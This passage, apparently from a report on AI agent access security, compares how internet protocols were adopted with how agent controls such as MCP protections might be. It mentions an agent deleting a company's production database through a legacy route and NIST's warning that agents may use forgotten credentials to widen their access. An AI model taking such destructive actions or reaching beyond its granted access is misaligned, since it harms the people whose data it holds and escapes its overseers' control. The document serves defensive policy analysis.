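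Several existing measures address that assumption. An organisation can accept an integration's calls only from known network addresses, or give the integration access to fewer records. It can also bind each token to a secret key that only the real client holds, though this helps less if the client stores the key with the token and attackers break into that system. All of these measures would be as useful for a conventional integration as for an agent.

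The attackers used scripts to copy the data, so this step did not require an AI agent. A careless employee could not have caused harm on this scale without first obtaining hundreds of companies' tokens. The harm was so widespread because one supplier held access for so many customers. Companies that connect agents to their email and files through an outside provider create the same concentration of access, even if the agents make no mistakes.

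Railway itself suffered a theft with a related cause in October 2026. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, describe how attackers obtained a credential that Railway's build servers used. Railway had meant the credential only for completing builds, but an internal scheduling system accepted its holder as a trusted client, and the attackers read customers' secrets. The theft affected at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. PocketOS's domain key had the same defect, in that the receiving system did not restrict it to the purpose its owner intended. The October attackers used AI tools to work quickly, whereas no attacker was directing the PocketOS agent. Railway eventually invalidated every user session and token, a drastic step to make sure that no stolen one still worked.

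### What four cases can support

The deletion at PocketOS shows that an agent can do serious damage through a legacy route without any attacker. Four cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and there is no total to divide them by, such as the number of agents with access to a production system or the number of deletions they carry out correctly.

The cases are also not typical. Crane's post, which described a nine-second deletion and included an apparent confession from the agent, drew more than 6.8 million views, according to Leib. That same month, antjanlaban lost a production database through the same operation and received a single reply on a support forum. Anyone counting incidents from news coverage would include the agent's deletion but miss the person's, and might overestimate the share of such losses that agents cause.

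First reports can also outlast later corrections. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* describes PocketOS working from a three-month-old backup with large gaps in its records, but does not mention that Railway recovered the data.

Vulnerability reports have a different bias. Silverfort and JFrog chose which products to examine, and security companies have a reason to publish the most severe flaws they find.

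Failures that a control prevents rarely become public. One did only because a customer mistakenly believed that a database had been erased. In May 2026, danniel-porto (2026) reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that Railway's dashboard assistant had erased the database while investigating a crash. The assistant had proposed removing the volume and creating a new one, but Railway holds such changes until the user approves them. The screenshots showed both changes as discarded, so neither had taken effect.

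## Adoption studies: what compatibility makes possible and what it delays

Leaving an old sign-in route open lets some callers avoid a newer control, but it also keeps existing software working while the control spreads. The history of the internet's core protocols shows both effects over more than forty years. Bucknall and colleagues use that history to warn about MCP, though parts of it also support gradual adoption.

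### A clean break in 1983

ARPANET, the American defence research network from which the internet grew, switched its basic protocol from NCP to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983. NCP was designed for a single uniform network and could not handle the radio and satellite links that the military's research agency was building. The TCP/IP specifications had appeared in September 1981. On the day of the switch, the network's operators permanently disabled NCP, so hosts could not fall back on it.

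They could do this because the Defense Department was in charge and the few users, mostly researchers, had about sixteen months to prepare. Later reformers lacked these advantages. In the 1980s the European Community, national telephone administrations and large computer makers backed a rival set of protocols called OSI. By the early 1990s, many of the committees writing OSI standards were organising their work by email over TCP/IP. The American and European mandates faded, and OSI almost disappeared.

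MCP is already too widespread for everyone to switch at once, as ARPANET did in 1983. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers about 15 months after the protocol's launch. The internet took roughly two decades to reach that many hosts. Two lead maintainers have ultimate authority over the MCP specification, but they can't turn off anybody's server.

### IPv6, a successor that could not talk to its predecessor

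Every device on the internet needs an address. Version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4) allows only a few billion, so engineers designed version 6 (IPv6), which became a standard in 1998 and allows vastly more. The two versions can't communicate directly. Bernstein, a cryptographer, imagined an early adopter with only an IPv6 address who can't reach the servers of Google, CNN or their own employer.

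Adopters therefore had to pay to run both IPv4 and IPv6, or use equipment that translated between them. For this reason, ARIN's *Economic Factors Affecting IPv6 Deployment* (2019) describes the change as a competition between standards rather than a migration. Leslie Daigle of the Internet Society called the lack of backward compatibility "the single critical failure" of IPv6, according to Computerworld's *Fatal flaw for IPv6*. That failure may have been unavoidable. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) notes that engineers explored designs that would have incorporated IPv4 unchanged, but none proved workable.

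After 28 years, IPv6 reaches about half of internet users. Ford's *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* reports that 50.10% of Google's users connected over IPv6 on 28 March 2026, the first time the share had passed half. The average across several sources was 43%. Adoption was 73% in France, 10% in Spain and 4% in Egypt.

The OECD's *The Economics of Transition to Internet Protocol Version 6 (IPv6)* found that backbone networks and router makers adopted IPv6 fairly quickly because the benefits to them were clear. Established internet providers had already invested in IPv4 and wanted a return on it, while newcomers such as the Indian mobile network Reliance Jio could save money by building on IPv6 from the start.

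In *The hidden standards war*, Kuerbis and Mueller (2020) expected translation equipment and more efficient use of IPv4 addresses to sustain a "mixed world" of IPv4 and IPv6 for the foreseeable future. Measures that help the two versions coexist have therefore also prolonged the use of IPv4.

### HTTPS and the insecure default

A website could offer HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, and still serve visitors over plain HTTP, so early adopters were not isolated. Yet adoption was slow. HTTPS became a standard in 2000, but for years it was used mainly for payments, where the card industry required it. In 2017 half of the most popular websites still used HTTP by default, and most smaller ones did not support HTTPS at all. Sites that adopted HTTPS had to buy certificates and go through a difficult installation, while those that did nothing had almost no direct costs.

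Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with making HTTPS widespread. Let's Encrypt, a certificate service, made certificates cheaper and simpler to obtain. Browsers began to warn people about unencrypted sites, and the American government required HTTPS on all federal websites by the end of 2016. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that the share of page loads in Chrome that used HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. These figures cannot show how much each change contributed, because the three came so close together.

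Growth in HTTPS use then levelled off. Most of the remaining HTTP traffic goes to private addresses, such as those of home routers and company intranets, which cannot easily get certificates because the same address refers to different machines on different networks. Some public sites used HTTP only to redirect visitors to their HTTPS version, but an attacker can use that unencrypted step to send a visitor somewhere else. Thompson and colleagues say that switching wasn't especially hard for many of the organisations running these sites, but nobody had given it attention.

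Google therefore changed Chrome's default, and the browser now asks for permission before it opens an insecure connection to a public site (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). When Google tested the new default on a small share of users, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. In 2015, when more than half of page loads were unencrypted, the same default would have interrupted people constantly.

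Compatibility let encryption spread to nearly the whole web before browsers put any obstacle in the way of unencrypted HTTP, but it also let HTTP remain an unchallenged fallback for 26 years after the HTTPS standard appeared. HTTPS has spread much further than IPv6, though compatibility may not be the only reason. A website can adopt HTTPS by changing its own server, while IPv6 also depends on internet providers and their equipment.

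### TLS 1.3 in the clothes of TLS 1.2

A new protocol sometimes has to look like the old one even when both ends support the new one. Many organisations have firewalls and other devices that inspect traffic between browsers and websites. When engineers tried out TLS 1.3, a significant number of these devices broke the connection because they did not recognise the new messages. Browser developers and website operators could not fix the devices, which belonged to other organisations.

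The designers made TLS 1.3 connections look like TLS 1.2 to firewalls. The browser's first message puts TLS 1.2 in the old version field and uses an extension, which older servers ignore, to list the versions the browser actually supports. In a compatibility mode, the two sides also exchange a few elements of TLS 1.2 that no longer have a function.

This kind of compatibility didn't weaken the encryption, because both ends still use TLS 1.3 and only the outward form of the messages is old. Continuing to accept TLS 1.2, by contrast, gives an attacker an older version to target. Developers of agent controls could make the same distinction. A new control can accept requests in the old format without keeping the old rules for granting them, as Railway did when it added a delay to deletions.

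### Signed names and signed routes

Two other protections work alongside older systems but have spread slowly. DNSSEC, which dates from 2005, adds signatures to the directory that translates website names into addresses, so a computer can detect a forged answer. Its adoption is still below 10%. Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), described in a 2012 standard, lets the holder of a block of internet addresses sign a record of which network may announce a route to it. RPKI only recently reached 50% coverage.

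A computer that ignores DNSSEC signatures can still look up a signed name, and a network that ignores RPKI can still exchange traffic. Incompatibility therefore does not explain why DNSSEC and RPKI have spread slowly. DNSSEC has spread slowly partly because signing a name brings little benefit until other people's software checks signatures, and checking brings little benefit until more names are signed.

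| Protocol | Date of standard | Adoption | Works with systems that lack it | What helped it spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 2000 | 95–99% of Chrome page loads by about 2020 | Yes | Cheaper certificates, browser warnings, a federal mandate |
| IPv6 | 1998 | About 42–50% of users | Not directly | New networks, large providers, state targets |
| DNSSEC | 2005 | Below 10% | Yes | No comparable change so far |
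| RPKI | 2012 | About 50% coverage | Yes | No single event that Bucknall and colleagues name |

Bucknall and colleagues treat all four as secure protocols that met similar obstacles. IPv6 fits that description least well because its main purpose is to provide more addresses.

### Why adopters wait

The benefit of a shared protocol depends on how many others use it, which economists call a network effect. Suppose that switching costs an organisation *c* and brings it a benefit *b* for each partner that has also switched. Switching is worthwhile only once more than *c*/*b* partners have switched, so if *c* is 100 and *b* is 2, the organisation needs more than 50. If everyone waits for that number, nobody switches, even though all of them might gain by switching together.

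Compatibility lowers *c*, because an early adopter can still reach everyone who has not switched. But it also means organisations lose little by staying with the old protocol. HTTPS roughly followed this pattern. Sites could adopt it early without much risk, but until browsers began to warn visitors, they took on little more risk by ignoring it.

An insecure alternative also affects what people will pay for a secure one. Bucknall and colleagues draw on research into how people anchor on the status quo. A company might accept the price of a secure system if it were the only one available, but see the same price as an unwelcome extra when it already runs a cheaper insecure one.

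A sample MCP server from Oracle's Java team, which scores how urgent a patient's complaint is, shows how little work switching can take. The developers left the existing route alone, so old clients work as before, and put a small adapter in front of it that handles only requests marked with the July 2026 version. Both routes call the same scoring code, and automated tests confirm that each still works. The adapter's stricter checks on how a request is formed apply only to new-style requests. That is harmless here, but if one of those checks were an agent control, old-style requests would bypass it.

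Network effects are also weaker for many agent controls than for internet protocols. An organisation that gives its agent narrower permissions benefits at once, whether or not anyone else does the same. The economic argument applies mainly to protections that work only if both sides adopt them, such as MCP's check on which sign-in service sent a reply.

### What agents can inherit from existing systems

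Agents can benefit from compatibility with identity systems that organisations already run. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project at NIST to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the first paper drew over 600 formal responses.

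NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on public comments, argues that most identity problems with agents are decades old: people share their passwords with agents, give them long-lived keys and grant them far too much access. Established standards already address much of this. OAuth can delegate limited access, SPIFFE gives running programs their own identities, and DPoP binds a token to its rightful holder. NIST expects these standards to need further development for agents, but sees them as the right starting point.

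An existing identity system also comes with established procedures. An organisation can disable an agent's account with the same tools it uses for departing employees. The agent's sign-ins go into logs that security staff already review, although those logs often don't separate the agent's actions from the user's. Staff also know how the system normally behaves and how it tends to fail. A new system built only for agents would start without any of this. The flaws in MCP's automatic client registration show the danger of giving developers an unfamiliar security task.

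NIST's argument supports building on existing access controls, but not keeping every older method of access. The post warns against static keys and shared passwords. It adds that agents may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access, which makes an unused key more dangerous than it was when only conventional programs ran on the same machine.

NIST also warns that, for consumers, the "secure path" must be the "easy path", or people will go on giving agents their passwords. Similarly, when an organisation closes an old access route, some users may find an unapproved way to keep their agents working instead of adopting the approved replacement.

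### When closing a route backfires

The numbers in this example are invented. An organisation has 1,000 agents. An old route serves 600 of them, each with a 2% chance of causing harm in a year, and a new route serves the other 400, each with a 0.5% chance. The expected number of harms per year is:

600 × 0.02 + 400 × 0.005 = 12 + 2 = 14

The organisation then closes the old route. A share *w* of the 600 agents moves to unmanaged keys, which employees create without telling the security team, and the risk for each of these agents is 5%. The rest move to the new route. The expected number of harms is now:

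600*w* × 0.05 + 600(1 − *w*) × 0.005 + 400 × 0.005 = 5 + 27*w*

Closing the route makes the organisation safer only if 5 + 27*w* is less than 14, so *w* must be below one third, which is fewer than 200 of the 600 agents ending up on unmanaged keys. If more than 200 do, the organisation is less safe, even though the route it removed was four times as risky as the new one.

The number of agents makes no difference to this threshold, which depends only on the three risks:

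break-even *w* = (old risk − new risk) / (unmanaged risk − new risk)

| Assumption changed | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Old route has a 4% risk | 78% |
| Old route has a 1% risk | 11% |
| Unmanaged keys have a 10% risk | 16% |
| The open old route also raises the new route's risk to 1% | 41% |

The last row represents a shared-component weakness like the one DROWN exploited. If unmanaged keys are no riskier than the old route, closing that route can't increase the expected harm.

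Waiting can also be worthwhile if the organisation uses the time to help agents migrate. Suppose that half the agents would move to unmanaged keys if the route closed today, but only a tenth would do so after a year of help. Over two years, closing now leads to 37 expected harms (18.5 a year), waiting a year and then closing leads to 21.7 (14 in the first year and 7.7 in the second), and leaving the route open leads to 28. But if only a tenth would move to unmanaged keys today, waiting a year adds 6.3 expected harms with no benefit.

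The example counts all harms equally, which favours whichever route has rare but severe ones. It leaves out the value of work that stops when an agent loses access. It also assumes that an agent's risk comes from its route, so that moving it to the new route cuts the risk to 0.5%. If the agents still on the old route are there because they are old, neglected or unusually powerful, moving them will help less.

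The operator can influence *w*. When Microsoft shut off basic authentication, customers could not create a riskier substitute for the same mail protocols, but a Railway customer whose OAuth token was too narrow could create a broader personal token. None of the adoption studies measures how many people react to a closure by finding a less secure route, so an organisation would need to estimate this from its own records before relying on the calculation.

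### Free tools, safer defaults and mandates

Bucknall and colleagues suggest three ways to speed up adoption of secure agent protocols, based on what worked for HTTPS. Developers could offer free, automatic scanning and certification of MCP servers. The official kits could warn users by default when an agent connects to an unverified server. Large companies and governments could require certification for critical servers.

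Free tools are the least risky of the three, since they lower the cost of the new route without closing the old one. But Let's Encrypt only had to confirm that an applicant controlled a web address, which a program can check. It is much harder to certify that an MCP server is trustworthy. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that behaved properly for 15 versions before it began secretly copying users' emails to an outsider. A scan of an earlier version would have found nothing wrong. Automatic tests for specific flaws, such as a sign-in service that accepts requests without PKCE, are closer to what Let's Encrypt did.

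The HTTPS record strongly supports safer defaults, but their timing matters. DeBlasio and colleagues explain that Chrome's earlier "Not Secure" label often went unnoticed and appeared only after the user's data was already exposed. A prompt before the connection is better, and Google could introduce one because few connections would still trigger it. Most MCP servers would start out unverified, so users would constantly see warnings and learn to click "allow" without thinking, as NIST fears they will with approval requests in general. When an agent works unattended, there may be no one to read the warning. Refusing weak connections by default avoids both problems but cuts off servers that have not adapted.

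A large platform can impose such a refusal quickly. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, published on 3 December 2026, announced that Chrome intends to stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256, a common type of key, from 15 March 2027. Affected websites have about fifteen weeks to get a new certificate, or visitors will see a full-page warning. MCP, by comparison, gives most deprecated features at least a year. Hosting companies have similar influence. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* finds that IPv6 is available on more than half of the website hosts it measured, largely because of a few big providers.

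Mandates have a mixed record. The federal HTTPS rule applied to websites that one government controlled, and required something browsers already supported. The OSI mandates failed because the technology was hard to implement and its rival was already in use. China's IPv6 targets were partly successful. Gong (2026) writes in *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, that the share of Chinese internet users with active IPv6 rose from 49% to 77% over the five-year plan that ended in 2025, and that the country exceeded all eight of its main targets. Yet IPv6 carried only about 34% of network traffic. A rule that requires support for a new method can meet its targets while most traffic still uses the old one. For agents, a mandate would need to measure how many calls go through the newer control rather than how many servers offer it.

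All three measures also need a secure method to promote, and Bucknall and colleagues concede that the MCP specification still lacks many critical security features. Anthropic and OX Security, for instance, disagreed about whether the way MCP starts local servers was a flaw in the protocol.

Bucknall and colleagues base their warning about MCP on an analogy with four protocols that all spread slowly. Because the comparison includes no cases of rapid adoption, it can't show how likely MCP is to follow the same course. They do not claim that MCP already has a security deficit.

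They nonetheless advise treating the internet's difficulties as a lower bound for those that agent protocols could face, which goes further than their evidence. Encrypting the web required action from millions of website operators, whereas a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, both help govern the foundation behind MCP and make widely used AI products. If their products stopped connecting to servers without a particular protection, many server operators would have to add it within months. But the companies could also decide that they would lose too many customers by dropping those connections.
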